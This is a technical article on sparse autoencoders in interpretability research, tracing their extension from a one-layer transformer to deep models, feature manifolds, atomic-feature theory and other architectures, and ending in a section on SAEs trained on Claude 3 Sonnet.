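# Scaling sparse autoencoders from one MLP layer to whole transformers and other architectures

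## The one-layer result and the questions it left open

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, and people can often say what a pattern stands for, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings. It drew wide attention in October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it at the AI company Anthropic to a very small language model, a one-layer transformer. The models that people use have many layers, and some are not transformers. It is still partly an open question whether the method carries over to them, and Barez, Wu and colleagues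 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list transferability beyond transformers among the field's unsolved problems.

### Transformers, neurons and superposition

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can include information from a noun earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In Anthropic's small model, the nonlinear function was ReLU, which sets negative numbers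 to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \text{attention}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x}'' = \mathbf{x}' + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}')$$

This running sum is the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and after the last block a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token, such as the residual stream after the third block or the neuron values inside one MLP layer.

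Trying to understand a network by finding what makes each neuron fire often fails, because a single neuron can fire on several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken's team found one in their model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image network, has one that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

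One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable only while few concepts are present at once. For example, three concepts might have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one is present at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and measurements along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so two numbers are enough to read all three concepts exactly. But if two concepts are present together at strength 1, each measures 0.5, half its true strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small artificial networks and showed that superposition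 can arise by itself when the useful concepts are sparse in the data.

Bricken's team tried to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D. Only one context occurs at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the network predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. The team therefore left the network unchanged and looked for the concepts in its activations after training.

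### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation of $n$ numbers, and choose a number of features $m$, usually larger than $n$. The ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into $m$ feature strengths, none of them negative. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of $W_d$) and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises, on average over a very large sample of activations,

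$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The loss doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful or how the rest of the network uses the activation.

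Here is a small example. Suppose a layer has three neurons, their activation is (7, 4, 0.2), and the offsets are zero. The dictionary includes feature 1 with direction (1, 0, 0) and feature 2 with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their encoder rows are (1, −0.75, 0) and (0, 1.25, 0), so the encoder computes 7 − 3 = 4 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2. Say that every other feature comes out negative, and the ReLU turns it off. The decoder then gives

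$$4\times(1,\,0,\,0) + 5\times(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (7,\,4,\,0)$$

which misses only the 0.2. The squared error is 0.04, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.9.

The encoder row for feature 1 differs from the feature's direction. Measuring along (1, 0, 0) would have given 7 because feature 2 overlaps with feature 1, and the −0.75 subtracts that overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found that the encoder rows of similar features tilt away from each other in their trained SAEs, so they kept the encoder and decoder weights separate.

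The L1 penalty also makes features activate systematically too weakly, even when they are the right features. For example, if an SAE with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2 with loss $(2-x)^2 + |x|$, the loss is lowest at $x = 1.5$.

### What the 2023 experiment found

The transformer had one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, or expansion factors from 1 to 256. Some features stopped firing during training, and the team periodically reset these dead features to fit activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. They chose a one-layer model because it took little compute to train, probably had fewer features to find,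 and made each feature's effect on the output nearly linear. They acknowledged that this linearity might make the results less likely to hold in deeper models.

Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature from the activation makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that tracks the feature best fires on a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody studying individual neurons would have found the feature.

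"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that this example was chosen because it was easy to analyse. To assess typical features, the paper relied on scoring. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, graded 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale up to 14 that covered how specific an explanation was and how well it matched both the feature's inputs and its effects. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample was small and Jermyn was the only judge, but the gap is very large. Automated scoring also favoured features. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and then used it to guess which output tokens it would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

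Replacing the real MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction tests how much of the layer the features capture. The replacement makes the model's predictions worse, but the increase in loss is only 21% of the increase from setting the activations to zero, so the dictionary is said to recover 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. These figures make the SAE look somewhat better than it is because, as the paper points out, a network with its only MLP layer switched off is a very weak baseline.

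They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and trained a separate dictionary for it. They matched each feature in the first dictionary to the feature in the second whose activity on the same text correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Two runs would be unlikely to agree this well if SAEs produced arbitrary patterns. But both networks had the same architecture and training text, so this tests about the weakest form of universality (the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features), and some of the agreement may come from the text itself.

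As well as adding new features, larger dictionaries split old ones into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three. One fired mostly on letters and one on digits, and the third puzzled the team until they noticed that its strings decoded to ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. One of the bigger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Feature splitting means that there may be no correct number of features to find. The team was optimistic about this and saw a small dictionary as a summary of a large one.

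### Earlier and parallel work on deeper models

Several groups had already gone beyond one layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of the transformer BERT, using an older iterative algorithm rather than an autoencoder. They reasoned that if the residual stream is a running sum, every layer should contain what the lower layers wrote. One of their features picks out "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". At the bottom of the network it did not separate the verb from other uses of the word, but by layer 4 it did so almost perfectly, about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

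The direct predecessor of the 2023 work is a December 2022 blog post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations out of known directions and found, to their mild surprise, that a plain SAE recovered those directions. On the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer, they could not tell whether they had found real features. They guessed that a model with a residual stream of width 256 might hold more than 100,000 features, and warned that the method could take more compute than training the model. Sharkey later regretted publishing the feature estimate, and suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

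Better results on multi-layer models came in 2023. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith (2023) studied one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. A few days later, in *Really strong features found in residual stream*, Smith reported more than 3,000 features in the residual stream. Removing these features had clearer effects on the output, but Smith had not yet compared the results with simpler methods.

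Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which appeared a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, then had one language model describe each feature and another predict its activity from the description. On average, SAE features scored well above random directions and standard statistical decompositions. Individual scores were uneven, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features of one dictionary, where 1 would be perfect.

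The SAEs' advantage shrank towards the end of the network. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the final layer the SAEs offered hardly any improvement. The SAEs may have failed there, or features in late layers may be harder to describe from their inputs alone. The reconstruction also lost information, and replacing the residual stream with it at layer 2 raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the effective number of choices for the next token) from 25 to 40.

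Cunningham's team had more trouble with MLP layers, where Anthropic's method had worked well. Many features died, especially in the middle and later layers. This could be due to the depth of the models or to differences in training. Cunningham's team trained on at most 50 million activations, while Anthropic trained on 8 billion and used a procedure for reviving dead features. The two papers don't show which difference was responsible, but they do loosely support each other. *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours* (2023), by one of Cunningham's co-authors, described them as a form of replication, since both teams had followed Sharkey's post without knowing of each other's work.

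### What remained to be done

Bricken and colleagues ended with a list of future work that put scaling to the largest models first. In their example, an MLP layer of width 10,000 with an expansion factor of 100 needs a million features. Each feature has 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the SAE for that layer has 20 billion parameters. The parameter count is $2Rn^2$ for expansion factor $R$ and width $n$, so doubling the width quadruples it. SAEs for a model with 50 such layers would have a trillion parameters in total. The 4,096-feature dictionary had only about 4.2 million, but that was already 32 times the number of weights in the MLP layer it described. Many features are also rare, so an SAE might have to be trained on a large part of the model's original training data.

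Nobody knew how the cost of training sparse autoencoders would grow with the size of the model being studied. A larger model might need a larger expansion factor, or only more data. "Towards Monosemanticity" called for scaling laws, formulas that would predict these requirements from smaller runs. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

Other problems on the list would remain even with unlimited computing power. The team had no good measure of a dictionary's quality. They had tried one based on information theory, but it did not track interpretability, so they fell back on a mixture of statistics and inspecting features by hand. Attention layers might also have superposition, but no one had a clear example of it. And if a dictionary had a million features, someone would still have to make sense of them all and their interactions. Automated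 explanation could help, but the team was uneasy about relying on AI to understand AI.

### Three senses of transfer

The claim that SAEs "work" on a new network can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Transfer of training* means that the SAE reconstructs the new network's activations accurately, with few features active at a time and few dead features. This is the easiest kind of transfer to measure, but on its own it is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right features. In Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's experiments on artificial data, an SAE with too small a sparsity penalty had low reconstruction error but missed the directions used to generate the data.

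*Transfer of interpretability* means that people, or language models standing in for them, can say what the features respond to. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) sets a strict standard, that an interpretable feature's values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. But a feature can meet this standard and have no role in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar automated scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken's team had already found that shuffling their model's weights raised the median automated score, because the dictionary filled with features that fire on one particular token and are trivial to describe. Human grading still favoured the trained model.

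*Transfer of function* means that the features are what the network computes with. Testing this requires changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. The one-layer model passed such tests, but it was close to an ideal subject because its MLP layer feeds almost directly into the output. In a deep network, many later layers lie between a given layer and the output. A concept's computation may also be spread over several layers (cross-layer superposition), so a dictionary for any single layer would capture only part of it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Sharkey, looking back at the 2022 post after both papers had appeared, was more doubtful, and thought that SAEs probably do not learn the most functionally relevant features and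 divide the network's concepts too finely.

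## Theoretical reasons why depth or a new architecture might defeat the method

Cross-layer superposition is one reason SAEs might fail on deep networks. Another possible obstacle, at any depth, is that some concepts may not be single directions. A larger dictionary may then use its extra features to describe the same few concepts more finely. Some researchers instead expect larger dictionaries to keep the concepts they have and add rarer ones.

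### One concept written by several layers

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say they believe that many concepts in large models are in cross-layer superposition, or "smeared" across layers. They base this belief on how training works. Training changes the weights to improve the network's predictions, which depend on the sum in the residual stream, and it often makes little difference which layer contributes to that sum. They suspect that the problem begins in fairly small models and gets worse with size.

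Suppose a network represents sarcasm with a direction **d** of length 1 in the residual stream. On a sarcastic sentence, the MLP in layer 5 adds 0.6**d** and the MLP in layer 6 adds 0.4**d**, so layer 7 receives a strength of 1. Layer 7 would receive the same input if the two MLPs added 0.3**d** and 0.7**d** instead.

An SAE on the output of layer 5's MLP receives sarcasm at strength 0.6, and one on layer 6's receives it at 0.4. Each may learn a sarcasm feature, but nothing connects the two, and anyone counting the network's concepts would count this one twice. The weaker part may also disappear, because the L1 penalty makes features activate too weakly. With the penalty that turned 2 into 1.5 in the earlier example, layer 5's part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 and layer 6's part vanishes, while the undivided concept would have survived at 0.5. (The penalty here is unrealistically heavy, to make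 the effect easy to see.)

The problem is worse if the layers handle different cases. Layer 5 might respond to exaggerated praise and layer 6 to understatement, with both writing along **d**. Each layer's dictionary then contains a narrow feature with an accurate description, but neither contains a feature for sarcasm in general. Both SAEs may still reconstruct their activations well.

An SAE on the residual stream after layer 6 receives the sum, 1.0**d**, and can represent sarcasm with one feature. This is partly why Templeton's team used the residual stream, which is also smaller than the MLP layer, so SAEs on it need less compute. However, the feature no longer shows which layers contributed to it.

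The residual stream also contains only what earlier layers have written. If layer 9 adds another 0.5**d** for deadpan remarks that layers 5 and 6 missed, that part is absent from the input to an SAE after layer 6, so the SAE's feature will appear to detect only some kinds of sarcasm. An SAE after layer 9 would receive all the contributions, but layers 7 and 8 have already computed with the incomplete version, and later layers can subtract from the stream as well as add to it. Templeton and colleagues consider the problem fundamental. They would ideally use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input and so describe what the layer does, but two separate transcoders would still each describe only a fragment of the feature. Crosscoders, which read from several layers at once, are one attempt to solve this.

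### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Bricken's team suspected that some concepts might be curves or surfaces in activation space, known as feature manifolds. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined this idea in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because its horizontal coordinate limits its vertical one and both are nonzero at most points.

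To look for such cases, they grouped SAE features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in calendar order on one circle and the months on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, even though it has the circles.

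They did not find many other clear examples, and could not tell whether such concepts are rare or their search was too weak.

An SAE can describe a circle of radius 1 exactly with four features, pointing right, up, left and down. A point halfway between right and up needs two features, each at strength 0.71, for an L1 penalty of 1.41$\lambda$. If a feature pointed straight at it, the penalty would be $\lambda$. With $n$ evenly spaced features and an ideal encoder, the penalty midway between neighbours is $\lambda/\cos(180°/n)$, or 1.08$\lambda$ for 8 features and 1.01$\lambda$ for 24. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a larger dictionary can always lower its loss by tiling the circle more finely.

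Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this does to a growing dictionary. Let concept $i$ occur with probability $p_i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains on it when the SAE gives it $n_i$ features. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ features among the concepts so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

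If every concept is a single direction that is either on or off, each concept needs only one feature, and the best dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common concepts. A larger dictionary also covers rarer concepts.

If every concept is a manifold whose loss falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, and frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then at the optimum an extra feature reduces the total loss equally whichever concept it goes to. This gives $n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, and the number covered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary a thousand times larger covers only about 126 times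 as many concepts. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

The model assumes that concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, which superposition violates, and that each feature serves only one concept. But the shape of real manifolds is the more important unknown. When the team trained SAEs on hollow spheres, the loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 features. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be present weakly or strongly, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension.

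A likely reason is that tiling relies on thresholds. A feature that fires on a 30-degree arc at radius 1 fires on about 120 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5, so narrow tiles stop working once the intensity (radius) varies. Engels and colleagues found that their circles vary in intensity and are closer to cones, which is favorable for SAEs.

Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. That range would be worrying if $\beta$ is small, but the estimate looks like a mistake. The measured frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, and in the model that exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the dictionary would be in the harmless regime for any $\beta$. This isn't strong reassurance, because tiling would itself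 distort the firing frequencies.

The paper also examines whether features crowd together, as they would if they finely tiled a circle. Few of the Gemma Scope features it examined had a near-duplicate, and in the dictionary it looked at closely, the near-duplicates were dead features. In an SAE trained on the image network InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of features had very close neighbours, though these may be copies of one another. The paper does not settle which regime real SAEs are in.

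Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for known manifolds in SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They found each manifold spread over many overlapping, partly redundant features, rather than the ideal of a small group that spans the whole manifold and fires together. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. So real SAEs use many more features on a manifold than it has dimensions, whereas the toy SAEs trained on data of varying intensity levelled off at about two per dimension. But the dictionaries had expansion factors of only 8 and 16, too narrow a range to show whether the number of features per manifold keeps growing with dictionary size. The paper also suggests that manifolds explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features,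 since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve.

Even the weekday circle may be less of a continuous manifold than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced such shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), but adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour Llama-3.1-8B predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

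They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. If so, tiling ends at seven features, because those can cover all seven points and an eighth would add nothing. The days of the week are an easy case for this argument, though, because there are only seven of them, and colour and temperature might behave differently.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what follows if the assumption behind SAEs is exactly true. They assume that every representation is a sum of directions from a fixed stock of $M$ atoms, with at most $K$ active at once and none at negative strength, and that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. They prove that this description is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any other dictionary that describes every input exactly with fewer features in total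 must use at least twice as many of them on some input.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and are trained on a limited sample of text. Under the paper's central theorem, the recovery principle, an undersized SAE with the right sparsity still recovers the most common atoms in its data, and a larger one recovers more of them. The guarantee covers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, where $m$ is the dictionary size. This guarantee is weak because the number of atoms it covers can grow much more slowly than the dictionary. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-1.5}$, that number grows only as the cube root of $m$, so a dictionary a thousand times larger is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many atoms. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

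The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features of a small dictionary also appear in every larger one trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary has both broad features and their narrower subtypes, so a broad feature that disappears through splitting eventually comes back.

The third prediction conflicts with the usual account of feature splitting, in which enlarging a dictionary only makes its features more specific. Suppose a network has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one feature, the SAE learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn all the atoms, so a general "pet" feature reappears.

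The tests used nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for search and comparison. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. (Some of the collections overlapped, but the comparison method had the same advantage.)

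Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on word beginnings, places and biological species. SAEs recovered every level of these hierarchies best at the two largest sizes. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature for words beginning with "a" activated on at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups. At 2,048 features, the closest match still activated on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of those beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". At 131,072 features, one feature again activated on at least 93% of every subgroup. But the dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest ones. So splitting may have more to do with overly strict sparsity than with dictionary size, as the team also suggests.

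These results are encouraging for scaling, but the 70% figure is weaker evidence against tiling than it appears. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and a finer tiling of a circle always has a feature within 45 degrees of each old one. Matching by when the features fire is a better test, because finer tiles fire on fewer inputs, and by that measure 60% to 66% of the features persisted. Also, 70% of 4,096 is fewer than 3,000 features, so the result is little evidence of what most of the other 128,000 features in the largest dictionary represent.

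An SAE may also do worse than the theory assumes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,200 planted directions in which two kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A third kind recovered nearly all of them. When some directions were much more common than others, the first two kinds recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This fits the predicted order of recovery, most common first, but not the hope that a large enough dictionary finds every direction.

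Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with their theory, since a few atoms with correlated strengths can trace out a curve. In their dictionaries, small sets of features reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. But the recovery theorem assumes that when several atoms are active, every combination of strengths can occur. It does not apply to a circle of fixed radius, where one strength determines the other. It comes closer to applying when the radius varies, which is also when Michaud's toy SAEs stopped tiling. The two theories therefore conflict less than they seem to, and much depends on how freely strengths vary in real networks.

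Neither embedding model is a test of depth. The SAEs received one final vector per text, so they could not reveal problems caused by concepts being spread across layers.

### What an SAE requires of an architecture

The SAE equations contain nothing specific to transformers. They assume that the activation is a vector, that concepts add up as directions scaled by their strengths, and that only a few are active at a time. The concepts must also sometimes occur separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Any network with a residual stream, recurrent or not, has suitable vectors, and there is no obvious reason for SAEs to work worse there than in a transformer.

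The memory of a recurrent network is harder. Some recurrent language models store past context in a matrix $S$, which they update at each token by a rule such as

$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1} + \mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^\top$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t$ is a key, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the value stored under it, and $a$ makes old entries fade. Multiplying $S$ by a key retrieves roughly its value. One can flatten the matrix into a vector and train an ordinary SAE on it, but a 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 16 needs about 8.6 billion parameters.

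The assumption that features are linear directions is a bigger problem. When the matrix is flattened into a vector, the same value stored under two perpendicular keys gives two perpendicular directions, so an SAE can't detect that they share a value. With 1,000 keys and 1,000 values, it might need a million features, one for each pair, while a method that used the matrix's rows and columns could need only 2,000. The sparsity assumption is also weaker, because the matrix adds up entries from many tokens. After a page of text, it may hold hundreds of associations, even if each token contributed only a few.

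A convolutional network, the classic design for images, produces a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. In InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, for instance, each vector has 480 numbers. Researchers usually treat each position's vector as a separate activation. This satisfies the first assumption, but it splits an object that covers several positions across several SAE inputs. Using the whole grid as one vector would keep the object together, but then the same object one step to the left would have a different direction.

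Sparsity may also be weaker in the early layers of an image network, since almost every patch contains edges and colours. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers, and suggests that higher-level concepts are rarer and so easier to superpose. Images also contain many quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle of an edge, so manifolds may matter more for images than for text.

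### Observations that would separate the theories

The most direct test of scaling would take a list of known concepts, such as towns ordered by how often texts mention them, and check which ones have a feature as the dictionary grows. If the atomic theory is right, larger dictionaries should steadily add features for less frequently mentioned towns. If new features are mostly tiling manifolds instead, the number of towns with a feature should fall further behind the dictionary's size, even as reconstruction keeps improving. Counting the features that fire would not distinguish the two cases, because features that tile a manifold also fire.

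Which features fire together should be more informative than their directions. In the framework of Bhalla and colleagues, features that divide a curve into separate pieces rarely fire together, while features in a compact group that spans the curve consistently do. In their tests on colours, days and temperatures, a measure based on joint firing identified which features belonged together, but similarity of direction did not. The lack of crowding in Gemma Scope is therefore weaker evidence against tiling than it first appears.

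It would also help to repeat the weekday experiments on a concept that is continuous, such as temperature. If ordinary text produces activations all along the temperature curve, and intermediate points have intermediate effects, there is no natural limit to how finely an SAE could tile the curve. The intervention has to come early in the network, because Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes in output even from the weekday ring when they intervened close to the final layer, but step-like changes when they intervened at layer 2.

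Cross-layer superposition could be widespread whether concepts are atoms or curves, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The test has to compare what each layer writes to the residual stream, because the stream carries features forward and the same feature can appear after layers 5 and 6 even if only layer 5 computed it. In the sarcasm example, one could remove the 0.6 that layer 5 contributes and measure layer 6's contribution again. If layer 6's 0.4 disappears, it was only amplifying a concept that layer 5 had already computed. If the 0.4 remains, each layer computes part of the concept independently, and an SAE trained on one layer's output misses the other's part.

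Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test of their predictions. Running that test at several depths of the same model would be worthwhile, since features that persist across dictionary sizes in the middle of a network might not persist near its beginning or end.

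## Training sparse autoencoders on large models and on every layer

Since 2024, several AI companies and a university group have trained SAEs on commercial models and on open models with up to 64 layers. Their results are the main evidence that SAE training and interpretability transfer to large models. Some projects trained one very large dictionary at a single layer, and others trained smaller ones at every layer. None trained very large dictionaries at every layer, which would take far more compute.

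### A single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The SAEs had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, as in 2023. The training text resembled Claude's pretraining data and included no images or conversations in Claude's chat format.

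The average number of features active on a token, which researchers call L0, was below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Larger dictionaries had a larger share of dead features, meaning features that never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, some 12 million.

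The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. To find the best balance between the two for a given amount of compute, the team trained many SAEs of different sizes for different lengths of time. The lowest loss they could reach fell as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase reduced it by about the same factor. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. Researchers had called for scaling laws like these in the 2023 paper. But these laws predict the training loss, which the team considers only a proxy for interpretability, and they come from one model, so they can't be used to predict how much compute a larger one would require.

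The team also checked which known concepts had a feature. They tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they took the five features that fired most strongly on its name. Claude explained each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept. Concepts that are common in the training text nearly always had a feature. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a dictionary needs about 12 million live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, and about a billion for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

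This could favour either steady coverage or tiling, depending on how quickly concepts become rare. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i$ (Zipf's law), the number of concepts above the threshold grows in proportion to the number of live features, which gives steady coverage. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$ instead, the number of concepts grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of live features, so most of the added features must represent something else, such as finer divisions of common concepts. The paper has examples of both. A group of earthquake features in the larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest, while one feature for San Francisco split into two and then eleven.

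The rule also suggests that some "dead" features do fire, but rarely. A feature that fires once in 12 million tokens has more than a 40% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million.

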